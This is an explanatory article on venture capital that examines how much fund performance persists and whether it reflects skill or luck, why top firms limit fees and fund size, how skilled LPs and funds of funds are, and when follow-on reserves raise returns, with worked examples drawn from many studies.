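If skill adds 1 point to a firm's score and the rest is long-tailed luck, a firm that scores 2 is more likely to be skilled than one that scores 20. To score 20, a skilled firm needs luck of 19 and an unskilled firm needs luck of 20. Those are almost equally likely, so a firm that scores 20 is barely more likely to be skilled than one picked at random.

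Denrell and colleagues simulated an industry in which new firms replace the worst 10% each period. When each firm drew its luck once, for life, from a long-tailed distribution, the proportion of skilled firms among the survivors rose at first and then fell back towards 50%. When firms drew new luck each period, the proportion kept rising, even with long tails. Surviving many periods is good evidence of skill if luck is independent in each, but one lucky draw can carry a firm through all of them if its effects last. For an LP, three good funds with different winners are more convincing than one spectacular fund and two poor ones with the same average.

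The long-tailed distribution in this model is extreme, and venture returns are probably less so. A huge success may still be better evidence of skill than a moderate one, though not in proportion to its size.

A 2012 model by Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu predicts that the most successful performers can be less able on average than those just below them. As Liu and Tsay explain in *A normative theory of luck* (2023), results in the model depend on ability and on how strongly early success leads to more success, as when a song spreads because it is already popular. If people differ less in ability than in the strength of that feedback, those at the very top are mostly people who had the strongest feedback and a lucky start. Liu and Tsay cite an analysis of 8,297 acts in the American singles chart between 1980 and 2008. Acts with a top-20 hit typically reached only about 40th to 45th place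 with their next single, while acts that had peaked between 22nd and 30th had the best prospects.

Venture capital may have feedback of this kind, because a firm that has done well may find it easier to get into good deals, but it may not have the same dip. Harris and colleagues found that funds that followed a top-quartile fund did best on average. Quartiles wouldn't reveal a dip confined to the top few per cent, so the question is open. In models of this type, the dip isn't always at the top either. In Liu and Tsay's model of academic citations, it occurs among papers with moderately high counts.

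Firms can also reach the top by taking more risk. In an example from Korteweg and Sørensen's draft, half of all firms earn either +10% or −10% on each fund and the other half earn either +25% or −25%, with a coin toss deciding between gain and loss. Every firm averages zero, yet a top-quarter fund, which must have earned +25%, is followed by another top-quarter fund half the time. That is a higher repeat rate than in the real data. However, these firms would also follow a top-quarter fund with a bottom-quarter one half the time. Harris and colleagues found that this happened in only 12.2% of cases, so risk-taking can't be the main reason why top venture firms repeat.

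### Larger skill differences before fees

In *Do You Get What You See in Private Equity?*, Juergens, Braun and Dong extend Korteweg and Sørensen's model to the gross returns of whole funds and single investments, and let firms differ in how much risk they take. They estimate much larger differences in skill. Measured relative to the market, the gap between firms at the 75th and 25th percentiles is 17% to 21% for funds and 23% to 26% for single investments. They also find that firms differ considerably in risk, but that the riskier ones don't earn higher expected returns.

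Both sets of estimates can be right, because LPs keep only part of what a firm earns on its companies, but fees can't explain the whole difference. If a GP takes 20% of profits, a 20-point gap between two profitable firms shrinks to about 16 points, which is still twice the gap Korteweg and Sørensen found. Better firms may charge more, which would narrow the gap further. The rest probably comes from which funds the two studies cover and how they measure returns.

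The disagreement matters less for an LP than it seems to, because the weight a record deserves depends on the ratio of skill to luck. If both are twice as large, the LP learns no faster. Juergens and colleagues also conclude that investors need many observations to learn how skilled a firm is.

Korteweg and Sørensen warn that an LP may not get those observations by studying a fund's 20 investments one by one, since the average of the 20 results is roughly the fund's return, which the LP already had. An LP can learn more from a fund's return if the fund contains many separate bets. In *Portfolio Management in Private Equity*, Brown, Fei and Robinson (2022) studied 5,925 investments by 467 buyout funds and found that skill explains only 4% to 6% of the variation in the return on a typical investment, but more than 40% of the variation between funds. The formula from the worked example gives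 nearly the same answer. If skill accounts for 5% of the variation in the return on one investment, the variance of luck is 19 times that of skill. These funds held about 13 investments each, so the weight is 13/(13 + 19), or 41%.

That is much higher than the 14% that Korteweg and Sørensen found for buyout funds. The formula treats the luck in each investment as independent, but investments in one fund often share an industry or a credit boom. Averaging also removes little luck from a venture fund when one company earns more than the other 19 together, because an LP judging the fund is then mostly judging one investment. Korteweg and Sørensen therefore think LPs need to look beyond returns, at which partners were responsible for which investments and how the firm is run.

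## Can outside investors profit from persistence?

Persistence in venture returns is a puzzle because it should disappear in a competitive market. LPs who see that a firm is good should offer it more money, and the firm should grow or raise its fees until its LPs do no better than they could elsewhere. Berk and Green (2004) turned this argument into a model in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets*.

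### Why skill shouldn't make investors richer

Berk and Green built the model for mutual funds, which investors can join or leave at any time. Managers differ in how far they can beat an index before costs. Costs rise faster than the size of the fund, because a manager with more money spreads research more thinly and pushes prices up when buying. Nobody knows at first who is good, so investors judge managers by past returns. They move their money until, for every fund,

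expected lead over the index before costs = running costs per dollar + fee

Suppose investors expect one manager, Ana, to beat the index by 10 percentage points a year before costs, and another, Ben, to beat it by 4. Both charge 2%, and every $100 million in a fund lowers its return by one point.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Expected lead before costs | 10 points | 4 points |
| Size at which investors stop adding money | $800m | $200m |
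| Running costs at that size | 8 points | 2 points |
| Fee | 2 points | 2 points |
| Investors' expected lead | 0 | 0 |
| Manager's yearly fees | $16m | $4m |

Ana is a much better manager than Ben and earns four times as much, but investors in either fund can expect only to match the index. If she has a bad year and investors cut their estimate of her lead to 8 points, they withdraw money until her fund shrinks to $600 million, at which size they can again expect to match the index. Past returns therefore predict a fund's size but not how well its investors will do.

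Ana could earn more by running a smaller fund. At $800 million, the last dollar beats the index by 10 cents a year before costs but adds 16 cents of costs, because it lowers the return on all the other dollars. She would earn the most, $25 million a year, with a $500 million fund and a 5% fee, and her investors would still match the index.

Farnsworth (2025), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets (Revisited)*, argues that Berk and Green mishandle how investment gains and losses move a fund away from its best size. The puzzle in venture capital depends only on the simpler point that investors compete for an advantage they can see.

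Venture LPs could profit from persistence. Even when firms were ranked by results known at fundraising, the top quarter in the data of Harris and colleagues went on to beat the index comfortably, while the bottom quarter only matched it. For example, if Ana capped her fund at $300 million and kept her fee at 2%, her investors would beat the index by 5 points, or $15 million a year. She could have kept that money by charging 7%.

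### Why top venture firms don't charge more

One reason to stay small is that venture investing is hard to scale, because a partner has time for only a limited number of companies. In the data of Harris and colleagues, the average venture fund raised $251 million, while the average buyout fund raised $1.14 billion. Before 2001, 85 of the 305 venture funds with a known predecessor were more than twice the size of that predecessor. Afterwards, only 45 of 460 were.

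If growth reduces returns, fast-growing funds should do worse. Harris and colleagues found no such effect after 2000 in their main regressions. But when they controlled for the fund before last instead of the latest one, funds that had grown by 50% to 100% had PMEs about 26% lower. Either way, limits to growth can't explain the puzzle alone, because Berk and Green's model already includes them, and Ana could stay at $300 million and still charge 7%.

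A firm that limits both its size and its fees has to turn investors away, and it may do this so that it can choose its LPs. *Limited Partner Performance and the Maturing of the Private Equity Industry* (Sensoy, Wang and Weisbach, 2013) cites a survey in which GPs said they preferred knowledgeable investors who would also back their later funds. Yale's endowment under David Swensen had a policy of reinvesting with the same firms to keep its place in their future funds. Such an LP is valuable to a firm that may have to raise money after a bad fund.

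Firms also like to seem exclusive, so their accounts of turning money away may be exaggerated. Sensoy and colleagues therefore looked for indirect signs that a firm had refused money. A firm has probably done so if its new fund is smaller than its record would predict, and older firms are more likely to refuse money than younger ones. Among funds from 1991 to 1998, these smaller funds and the funds of older firms did better than the rest, which fits the rationing explanation. Among funds from 1999 to 2006, most of that advantage had disappeared.

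Venture firms may still be rationing access to their funds. Harris and colleagues write that firms now rely more on their existing LPs and put in more of their own money. They doubt this can last, because strong demand usually raises either the price or the quantity.

Hochberg, Ljungqvist and Vissing-Jorgensen (2014), in *Informational Holdup and Performance Persistence in Venture Capital*, offer a reason why a firm might be unable to charge more. Existing LPs learn how skilled the firm is, while outsiders see only its returns. Suppose Ana's record would fit either a 10-point manager or a 4-point one, and only her existing LPs know which she is. If she asks them for a 7% fee, they can threaten to leave. Outsiders would take their departure as a sign that she was a 4-point manager, whose $300 million fund would trail the index by a point a year even with a 2% fee. They would refuse to invest,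 so Ana has to let her existing LPs keep some of the gain.

This "hold-up" theory predicts that returns after fees will persist, and that insiders will know things that outsiders can't see in their figures. According to Harris and colleagues, Hochberg and colleagues found that performance persisted among venture funds from 1980 to 2002, and that a fund's final result predicted the next fund's performance much better than its interim result did. This fits the theory but supports it only weakly, because final results would be a better guide than early estimates even if insiders knew nothing extra.

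A more direct test is to compare the funds that insiders back with those they decline. In Sensoy and colleagues' data for 1991 to 1998, venture funds in which endowments reinvested had an average IRR of 62.6%, while those they declined averaged 59.1%. The gap is small for investors who supposedly knew the firms well. However, a firm can replace one departing endowment more easily than all its LPs, and a firm that everyone deserts can't raise its next fund, so that fund is missing from the data. The theory also doesn't by itself explain why persistence faded in buyouts, where existing LPs watch firms just as closely.

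### Do some LPs choose better than others?

American endowments once seemed far better than other LPs at choosing funds. Lerner, Schoar and Wongsunwai (2007), in *Smart Institutions, Foolish Choices*, found that endowments' annual returns from private equity were nearly 21 percentage points above average. In the draft by Lerner, Schoar and Wong (2005), the gap was nearly 14 points. Institutional Investor reported that the draft covered funds from 1991 to 2001, with an average IRR of 6.7% overall, 20% for endowments' funds and −3% for commercial banks'. The gap probably grew partly because the published comparison stopped at 1998, leaving out funds that invested just before the dot-com crash.

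Lerner and colleagues attributed endowments' success mostly to judgement. Firms usually offer existing LPs a place in the next fund, so an LP's decision to accept or decline shows how well it judges a firm it already has access to. Endowments made this decision better than most LPs.

Sensoy and colleagues studied 14,380 investments by 1,852 LPs and concluded that endowments' advantage in the 1990s came mostly from access. Endowments' funds from 1991 to 1998 had an average IRR of 35.7%, compared with 23.7% for the average fund. The whole advantage came from venture capital, and endowments' buyout funds were slightly below average. Across both types, even the funds that endowments declined to back again, with an average IRR of 24.6%, beat the funds in which other LPs reinvested, so endowments were apparently already with better firms. Good judgement might have led them to those firms years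 earlier, but Sensoy and colleagues found that endowments chose no better than other LPs among firms' first funds, which rarely turn investors away.

The advantage then disappeared. Endowments' funds from 1999 to 2006 had an average IRR of 5.8%, the lowest of any type of LP, against 7.9% for the average fund. The differences between types of LP were no longer statistically significant.

Individual LPs can perform differently even when endowments, pension funds and banks perform equally well on average. Cavagnaro, Sensoy and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring Institutional Investors’ Skill at Making Private Equity Investments*, examined 27,283 investments by 1,209 LPs in funds from 1991 to 2011. They first counted how often each LP's funds finished in the top half of their type and vintage. If all LPs were equally good, each investment would have an even chance of doing so. How often this happened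 varied more across LPs than in simulations based on that assumption, so more LPs did consistently well or consistently badly than chance would produce.

To measure the difference, Cavagnaro and colleagues used Korteweg and Sørensen's model to remove luck from each fund's return, then estimated how well each LP picked good firms. An LP one standard deviation above average in skill, which is better than about 84% of LPs, earned one to two percentage points more a year. For venture alone, the estimate was 2 to 4.5 points. The effect weakened over time. The overall estimate comes from the version published in 2019; *Measuring Institutional Investors' Skill from Their Investments in Private Equity*, an earlier draft, put it at about three points.

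Access explains some of this gap but probably not all of it. Skill still mattered when Cavagnaro and colleagues looked only at first-time funds, or only at funds in which an LP was reinvesting. Risk-taking doesn't explain the gap well. Taking more risk would make an LP's best results better and its worst results worse, but the skilled LPs did better across the whole range.

### Paying a fund of funds to choose

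A newcomer can draw on someone else's contacts and experience by investing through a fund of funds, which pools its clients' money, invests it in other firms' funds and charges its own fee on top of theirs. Harris and colleagues cite their 2018 study, which found that venture funds of funds performed well enough to justify their fees and buyout funds of funds did not. They infer that venture funds of funds can identify better funds in advance, though access to funds that refuse other investors might also explain the result.

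The difference between venture and buyouts fits the estimates of LP skill. A fund of funds that charges 1% a year has to beat the average fund by about a percentage point a year to cover its fee. That is easier in venture, where returns differ more between investors who choose funds well and those who choose badly. But a fund of funds that only covers its fee gives its clients an average return and keeps the value of its skill and contacts for itself, much as Ana does in Berk and Green's model.

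### What can a newcomer expect?

A newcomer who chooses funds by past results should expect to gain very little. After 2000, the average PME was 1.27 for all funds with a known predecessor and 1.37 for funds from firms that were in the top quarter at fundraising. Earning the higher average assumes that an LP can invest in every fund, which a newcomer can't do.

Being shut out of a few funds could cancel an outside investor's whole advantage of 0.10. As an invented example, suppose that 17 of the 168 funds from top-quarter firms were closed to new investors, and that those 17 had an average PME of 3. The other 151 would then average about 1.19. All the funds studied, excluding the same 17, would average about 1.20, so a new investor would have gained nothing by picking top-quarter firms.

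Reported results also look best when new investors see them. Barber and Yasuda (2015), in *Interim Fund Performance and Fundraising in Private Equity*, studied more than 800 American funds from 1993 to 2009. Venture firms with a top-quarter fund raised another at 4.5 times the rate of firms with a bottom-quarter fund, so firms had good reason to raise money while their funds ranked high. The typical venture fund's rank peaked just as its firm finished fundraising, then fell.

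Some firms had sold a successful company and used that success to raise money. But among small, young or little-known firms that had sold few companies, ranks also peaked and then fell, and the firms cut their valuations more often and more deeply after fundraising. Barber and Yasuda interpret this as evidence that some of these firms had inflated their figures. New investors are most likely to be able to invest with firms like these, and should give little weight to a high rank that depends on unsold companies.

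Past results are more useful for avoiding weak firms, which have no reason to turn money away. But after 2000, only 45 funds came from firms that were in the bottom quarter when they raised the fund, and leaving those funds out would have raised the group's average PME only from 1.27 to about 1.29.

First-time funds are usually open to new investors and have done well on average since 2000. But a few very large successes probably account for much of that average, so a new investor would need to hold many of these funds or be good at judging managers who have no track record.

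A new investor without special access or unusual judgement can therefore expect roughly the average return of the funds that will accept its money, which may be lower than the published average for all venture funds. The year a fund starts will probably matter more than whether its firm is ranked high or low. Venture funds started in 2006 had an average PME of 0.82, while those started in 2012 averaged 1.80, although unsold companies made up 62% of the later funds' value at the end of 2020.

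## When would follow-on reserves raise returns in principle?

Reserves let a venture fund stop funding start-ups that are failing and put extra money into those that appear to be winning. Investors often don't distinguish between the two. Cutting off failing start-ups usually raises returns if early results are reasonably informative. Putting more money into apparent winners raises returns only if their shares are still cheap enough, and other investors have usually seen the good news too, which can push up the price.

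### The option to stop

Suppose 20 start-ups each need $6 million before anyone will buy them. Two will sell for $100 million each, and the other 18 will be worthless. An investor who owns all 20 and gives each one the full $6 million at the start spends $120 million and gets back $200 million, or 1.67 times the money.

Under staged financing, each company gets $2 million at first and the other $4 million only if it passes an early test, such as winning paying customers. The test passes 90% of the hits, but also 40% of the others. On average, 1.8 hits and 7.2 others pass, or nine companies in all. The investor spends $40 million on the first stage and $36 million on the second, and gets back $180 million, or 2.37 times the money. Refusing more money to the 11 companies that fail saves $44 million but loses 0.2 hits on average, worth $20 million.

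New investors can supply the second-stage money for the companies that pass. A fund with no reserves is then just as well protected against failures, because it too has risked only $2 million on each company. Reserves matter more when a promising company can't find anyone else to invest.

Staging doesn't require much skill at picking winners, either. The investor in the example gives $4 million to each of the nine companies that pass. Putting $12 million into each of the three that look best would rely much more on the same imperfect test.

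### The reserve formula

Suppose a fund puts an amount I into first cheques, which return m₁ times the money, and an amount R into follow-ons, which return m₂ times the money. The fund's gross multiple is

(I × m₁ + R × m₂)/(I + R)

Without reserves it would be m₁, so the reserves change it by

R × (m₂ − m₁)/(I + R)

Follow-ons raise a fund's multiple only if the multiple they earn, m₂, is greater than the multiple on first cheques, m₁. A fund that earns 3 times its money on $40 million of first cheques and 2 times on $40 million of follow-ons has an overall multiple of 2.5, compared with 3 on the first cheques alone.

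The condition is hard to meet because successful companies sell shares at higher prices in later rounds. If a share costs $1 at the seed round and $3 at the Series A, and finally sells for $30, the first cheque returns 30 times the money and the follow-on returns 10 times. Follow-ons can beat first cheques only if the fund avoids enough of the failures to make up for the higher price. If share prices have tripled, the first cheques to companies that get follow-ons must return, on average, more than three times the average for all the fund's first cheques.

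Multiples also don't account for how long money is invested, which makes follow-ons look worse than they are. A follow-on that triples in five years earns 24.6% a year, while a first cheque that returns five times the money in ten years earns 17.5%. Reserves can therefore lower a fund's multiple while raising its IRR.

### Comparing a follow-on with the best new investment

The formula describes what reserves do to a fund's record, but it is a poor guide to whether a firm should make a particular follow-on. By then the first cheques are spent and no decision can change m₁. What matters is how much the same money could earn elsewhere. Here are two invented funds that have each put half their money into first cheques:

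| | Fund X | Fund Y |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple on first cheques | 5 | 1.5 |
| Expected multiple on follow-ons | 3 | 2 |
| Expected multiple on the best new start-ups | 2 | 3 |
| Fund's multiple if the other half goes to follow-ons | 4 | 1.75 |
| Fund's multiple if the other half goes to new start-ups | 3.5 | 2.25 |

Fund X should follow on even though this would lower its multiple from 5 to 4, because investing in new start-ups would lower it further. Fund Y should invest in new start-ups instead, because they would raise its multiple more than follow-ons would.

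Sapphire Ventures' *Dirty Secret* (2022) recommends this comparison to GPs. Sapphire Ventures has an arm that invests in other firms' early-stage funds, so it writes as an LP. *Dirty Secret* adds that a GP who sees no very profitable use for the last of a fund's money can choose not to call it. A follow-on then has to return more than the LPs would earn by using the cash elsewhere.

Hunter Walk co-founded the seed firm Homebrew when the usual advice was to reserve 20% to 50% of a fund for follow-ons. Walk now thinks that early-stage funds of $100 million or less should reserve almost nothing. In *I've Changed My Mind*, Walk (2026) objects to reserves mainly because they discourage investors from comparing a follow-on with the best new start-up on offer, as money set aside for follow-ons tends to get spent on them. Walk would still make an occasional follow-on if it beat that start-up.

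### When the share price absorbs the good news

Suppose the 20 start-ups from the earlier example now sell shares. Before the test, each has a 10% chance of being a hit. On average, 1.8 of the nine that pass are hits, so a company that passes has a 20% chance. A company that fails has a chance of less than 2%.

Suppose that a seed share costs $1 and will be worth $30 if the company is a hit and nothing otherwise. First cheques then return 3 times the money on average (10% × 30). After a company passes the test, its shares have an expected final value of $6 (20% × 30), and the return on a follow-on depends on the new price:

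| Share price after passing the test | Expected multiple on a follow-on |
|---|---|
| $1 (unchanged) | 6 |
| $2 (doubled) | 3 |
| $3 (tripled) | 2 |

If a company has become twice as likely to succeed and its share price has also doubled, a follow-on investment has the same expected multiple as a first cheque to an untested company. The fund's existing shares have doubled in value, but the good news gives it no reason to buy more. If the price has tripled, the fund would do better to back a new company. Donors don't buy shares, so a higher price can't cancel out good news for them.

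If everyone can see the test result, competing buyers should push the price to about $2. They may push it higher, because some investors will accept a lower return from a company with a 20% chance, which is a safer bet than one with a 10% chance and will pay off sooner. Walk thinks this has happened. Series A investors used to want about the same returns as seed investors, but very large firms now invest at every stage and accept less. Walk thinks their bidding has made pricing a follow-on round more like an auction than a valuation.

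The proportion of start-ups that reach Series A roughly limits what a fund can afford to pay for shares in that round. Carta's *The Median VC Fund Should Not Be Expected to Beat the S&P* reports that about 40% to 45% of companies in a given cohort reach Series A. Even if all the future value lay in those companies, reaching Series A would multiply a start-up's expected value by only 2.2 to 2.5. If share prices rise by more than that between the seed round and Series A, a fund that buys shares in every Series A will earn a lower multiple on them than on its seed cheques.

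Prices seem to reflect most good news even at the seed round. Othman (2025), in *Are “Consensus” Seed Rounds Better?*, examined more than 6,000 first rounds from 2015 to 2021 on AngelList, an online platform for investing in start-ups. Among the most expensive tenth, 42.2% were worth at least 1.1 times their purchase price by November 2025, compared with 29.4% of the cheapest tenth. But price showed no clear relationship with the chance of returning ten times the money or more, and investments that do so make most of the profit. The most expensive tenth ranked fifth out of ten on this measure and the cheapest ranked sixth. Othman concludes that the expensive companies may be much better companies but not much better investments.

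Seed companies that look like winners have since become much more expensive. *Top Seed Valuations Hit Record Highs in Q2 2026* (Walker, 2026) reports that the top 5% of seed rounds were valued above $200.4 million in the second quarter of 2026, up from $72.2 million a year earlier. To return ten times a seed investor's money, a company valued at $200 million in its seed round has to reach $2 billion, or more if later rounds dilute the investor's stake.

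### What gives an existing investor an edge?

An existing investor can still gain from following on if it knows something that the price doesn't reflect. Suppose a partner sits on the boards of all nine companies that passed the test and can see whether their customers are staying. Customers stay at 80% of the hits and 30% of the others, so on average they stay at 3.6 of the nine companies, each with a 40% chance of being a hit. If outsiders have seen only the original test, shares in these companies still cost $2, and a follow-on returns an average of 6 times the money (40% × 30/2). In the other 5.4 companies, a follow-on on average returns only the money invested. A fund that ignores what the partner knows and follows on in all nine gets 3 times its money.

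Private information takes time to build up, and Walk thinks funds now have too little of it. The next round often comes weeks or months after the first, when the company has little new to show. A start-up that looks strong by then may only have started fast. Founders can also limit an insider's advantage. *Informational Holdup by Venture Capital Syndicates* models start-ups that choose early investors of differing skill so that they might still raise money elsewhere if those investors refuse to continue.

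By the same arithmetic, a fund's follow-ons return less when other investors are better informed. Suppose new investors know which 3.6 companies are the good ones and take half of the shares the fund wanted to buy in them. The fund, which can't tell the companies apart, gets all the shares it asks for in the other 5.4. Its follow-ons then return 2.25 times the money instead of 3. This is adverse selection, and a pro rata right doesn't fully protect against it. Walk has seen founders and new investors ignore earlier backers or press them to buy less than their share.

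First cheques also show signs of adverse selection. In *The Truth About Check Sizing*, Othman (2025) compared the size of more than 15,000 seed investments with the same GP's typical cheque that year. Cheques less than half the usual size had the highest average multiples, apparently because GPs wrote them when popular companies had little room for more investment. Cheques more than twice the usual size did only 1% better than typical ones. Othman suggests that a large cheque reflects the GP's enthusiasm, which is a good sign, but also the company's willingness to let the GP invest so much, which is a bad one.

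Othman also tested whether some GPs were good at deciding which companies should get larger cheques, by shuffling each GP's cheques among the same companies 1,000 times. Of the 56 GPs with enough investments, only three clearly did better than the shuffled versions both before and after 2020. GPs made these decisions before they had worked with the companies, so the results don't rule out skill at the second cheque. But they are a reason not to assume that a good investor knows where to concentrate money.

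A fund might also get a favourable price by investing before a company looks for outside money. AVC's *On Getting An Outside Lead* (2014) gives the example of the venture firm Sequoia, which led YouTube's Series A and, as far as Fred Wilson could tell, every later round until Google bought the company. This let Sequoia keep adding to a very profitable investment. But a fund that already owns a tenth of a company and buys few new shares gains from a high price, because the company then gives away less of itself to raise the same sum. *May the Force Be With You* (Hellmann and Thiele, 2020) presents a model in which powerful investors usually push valuations down, but may push them up in later rounds once they are insiders. Buying without outside competition also has a risk, since *Inside Rounds and VC Returns* (Rhodes-Kropf, 2015) found that rounds with only existing investors led to more failures.

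Follow-on money can raise a fund's returns even at a fair price if it makes the company more likely to succeed. Suppose that a fund invests $2 million at $2 a share, that this raises the company's chance of being a hit from 20% to 25%, and that shares in a hit are worth $30. The new shares have an expected value of $7.5 million (25% × 30/2 × $2 million). The extra five percentage points also add $3 million to the expected value of the fund's 2 million seed shares. The $2 million therefore adds $10.5 million in expected value, or 5.25 times the money, compared with 3 times if the investment had no effect on the company. That benefit disappears if another investor would have supplied the same $2 million.

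This is the best argument for defensive follow-ons. Another is that a fund must follow on because refusing would alarm other investors. Walk considers this risk overblown. A firm can reduce it further by rarely making follow-ons and saying so in advance, because outsiders then have less reason to take a refusal as bad news.

### Sapphire's model of a successful fund

In Sapphire's model, the return on reserves depends heavily on which companies get them. The model resembles the best funds in Sapphire's portfolio, those worth more than five times what they had invested. On average, the top company in those funds was valued at about 90 times cost, the second at about 25 times cost, and the rest at one times cost. These valuations date from September 2021, during a boom, and some of the companies had not yet been sold.

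The GP in the model invests $2 million in each of 25 start-ups for a 10% stake. One returns 90 times the money, one returns 25 times, and the other 23 return an average of 1 times. The $50 million of first cheques returns $276 million, or about 5.5 times the money. The GP then invests $50 million of reserves at Series A, at a valuation of $70 million per company.

| Where the reserves go | Multiple on reserves | Fund's gross multiple | LPs' net multiple |
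|---|---|---|---|
| No reserves | | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| Half to the three best companies, half to failures | 8.6 | 7.1 | 5.0 |
| Equal sums to all 17 companies that raise a Series A | 3.4 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| Equal sums again, but missing the best company | about 1.3 | 3.4 | 2.5 |

Because the reserves equal the first cheques in size, the fund's gross multiple is the average of the returns on each. Reserves raise that multiple only if they return more than 5.5 times the money invested. That happens only when the GP puts a third of them into the two big winners, which return 38 and 11 times the follow-on money. A GP who follows on in every company that raises a Series A lowers the fund's multiple, even though those companies include both winners.

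The successful case would be very hard to carry out. If the GP splits half of the reserves equally among the three best companies, each gets about $8.3 million. A company that sells a typical 18% stake at a valuation of $70 million raises only $12.6 million, so the GP would need to buy two-thirds of the round. The GP's pro rata right would cover only a tenth of the round, or $1.26 million. A GP who knew both winners in advance but could invest only that much in each would raise the fund's gross multiple from 5.5 to about 6.4.

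The model also overstates what follow-ons earn. The best company sells for about $2.7 billion, and its multiple of 38 (2,700/70) assumes that it issues no more shares after its Series A. If later rounds diluted the Series A shares by a fifth, the multiple would be about 31.

The model also makes reserves look worse by assuming that 68% of the start-ups raise a Series A, well above the 40% to 45% that Carta reports. If only 11 of the 25 did, and both winners were among them, equal follow-ons would return roughly 5 times the money instead of 3.4. That is close to break-even, so the model doesn't prove that spreading reserves evenly is a serious mistake. The return on reserves depends as much on how well the Series A separates good companies from bad ones as on the GP's own judgement.

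### How the GP can gain while its LPs' multiple falls

A GP receives a share of the fund's dollar profits, so it can gain from reserves that lower the fund's multiple. If the $50 million of reserves in Sapphire's model only doubles, it adds $50 million of profit. The GP's share then rises from $44 million to $55 million, while the LPs' net multiple falls from 4.0 to 2.7.

Even in the worst case in the table, where the GP misses the best company, its share of the profits rises to $48 million. Management fees add to the incentive to hold reserves, because a GP that raises a larger fund for them collects fees on the whole amount.

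But the LPs aren't necessarily worse off. The fund with reserves is twice as large, so a net multiple of 2.7 means the extra money returned about 1.4 times what the LPs put in (the average of 4.0 and 1.4 is 2.7). That is poor if they could have invested in another fund like the first one, but it may be acceptable if their alternative was a weak fund or cash. If the reserves return 5 times the money before fees, the LPs' net multiple falls only to 3.8, and the extra money returns about 3.6 times what they put in, which few LPs would turn down. The conflict arises because the GP gains from reserves that make any profit, while LPs gain only if the reserves beat their other options.

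A GP does have some reason to protect its multiple, since a low one makes the next fund harder to raise. Sapphire also points to recycling, in which a GP reinvests the proceeds of early sales instead of paying them out. Recycling makes up for money lost to fees and can finance follow-ons without a larger fund. Walk says Homebrew invested more than 120% of each of its first two funds by recycling.

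### The case for more first cheques

A firm that holds back half its money can write only half as many first cheques. Without reserves, the imaginary $100 million fund could have written 40 cheques of $2 million instead of 20. If each start-up has a 10% chance of being a hit, the chance of owning no hits is 12% with 20 start-ups and 1.5% with 40.

The boldest version of this argument comes from AngelList's Abe Othman, whose *Startup Growth and Venture Returns* (2019) claimed that seed investors would raise their expected return by backing every credible deal. In ten-year simulations, fewer than 10% of investors beat that approach, even with some skill. Growth was also fastest in the first year after the seed round and slowed from the second year onwards, which favours investing early over investing later. In Kauffman Fellows' *Venture Returns With Abe Othman of AngelList* (2019), Othman explained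 that without perfect foresight, any selective investor will eventually miss a company so successful that those who backed everyone earn more. AngelList has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it earns fees when people invest through it.

Whether making more investments raises the expected return depends on how much rarer investments become as the multiple they return increases. Suppose that returns follow a power law with exponent α, in which doubling the multiple makes investments 2^(α − 1) times rarer. If α is below 2, each higher range of multiples contributes more to the total return than the one below. For example, when α is 1.8, investments that return 20 to 40 times the money are 1.74 times rarer than those that return 10 to 20 times, but each is worth twice as much. The average then has no upper limit and tends to keep rising as an investor makes more investments. If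 α is above 2, say 2.3, each higher range is 2.46 times rarer and contributes less than the one below, so the average approaches a fixed value as the number of investments grows.

In *What AngelList Data Says About Power-Law Returns In Venture Capital*, Othman (2020) estimated an α of about 2.3 from 1,808 investments. With that value, writing more cheques doesn't raise the expected return per dollar. This may still be compatible with AngelList's 2019 result, because the 2020 data included Series A and B rounds, where returns are less extreme. Tringas notes in *On Indexing* that the 2019 result holds only for the earliest rounds.

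Spreading money still helps a typical investor when the average return is finite. Suppose each start-up has a 1% chance of returning 200 times the money and otherwise returns nothing. The expected multiple is 2 whether a fund backs 10 companies or 100, but the chance of losing everything is 90% with 10 companies and 37% with 100. In Othman's simulations with the AngelList returns, an equal investment in all 1,808 companies beat 66% of random ten-company portfolios before fees and 74% after fees. Before fees, the ten-company portfolios earned the same on average as the portfolio of all 1,808, but a few with enormous winners pulled that average up.

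Cheaper experiments strengthen the case for more first cheques. *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital* (Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2015) connects changes in how venture firms invest with the cost of such experiments. If the early test in the staging example cost $500,000 instead of $2 million, the same $40 million could test 80 start-ups instead of 20, and an average of 7.2 hits would pass instead of 1.8. But 36 companies would pass in total, and they would need $4 million each for the second stage, or $144 million. A small fund could pay for the tests but would need other investors to finance the second stage.

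A firm can spread its money only as far as the supply of good start-ups allows. In the 2025 study of seed prices, Othman qualified the advice to back everyone, because further down the list of start-ups, the chance of a huge success falls faster than prices do. Below what Othman calls the "credible deal threshold", more investments no longer bring higher average returns. Othman may have moved further from that advice since, as AngelList's *Abe Othman* page lists a September 2026 post called *The Impossibility of "Indexing" Seed*. If a firm finds only 25 credible start-ups, its best alternative to a follow-on is a 26th that it doesn't believe in, so even a fairly priced Series A in one of the 25 may be the better investment.

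## Do follow-on investments pay off in practice?

Academic studies agree that follow-ons usually do badly when they keep alive a company that no new investor will fund. It is much less clear whether venture funds gain by buying more of their best companies. Most of the data on this come from firms with a commercial interest, and few of them compare a follow-on with what the same money could have earned elsewhere.

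### When no outsider will invest

In an outside round, a new investor sets the price and existing investors usually buy alongside, while in an inside round the existing investors set the price themselves. Rhodes-Kropf, Michael Ewens and Ilya Strebulaev found that companies were more likely to fail and less likely to go public after inside rounds, and that these rounds returned lower multiples. They considered whether their own measure of returns was wrong, whether investors were clinging to bad decisions, and whether the companies had raised too little money, but the link between inside rounds and poor results remained strong.

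Broughman and Fried (2012), in *Do VCs Use Inside Rounds to Dilute Founders?*, tested another explanation for inside rounds, that investors who control a company's board use them to sell themselves cheap shares and leave the founder with almost nothing. They collected the terms of 90 follow-on rounds at 45 Silicon Valley companies that were sold in 2003 or 2004, and asked the founders what had happened.

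| Company's valuation since the previous round | 26 inside rounds | 64 outside rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | 8% | 67% |
| Stayed the same | 35% | 8% |
| Fell | 58% | 25% |

Most of the inside rounds were rescues. Almost every founder said the existing investors had urged the company to find outside money and turned to an inside round only when it couldn't get any on acceptable terms. Four of the 21 companies with an inside round sold for a profit, compared with 12 of the 24 without one.

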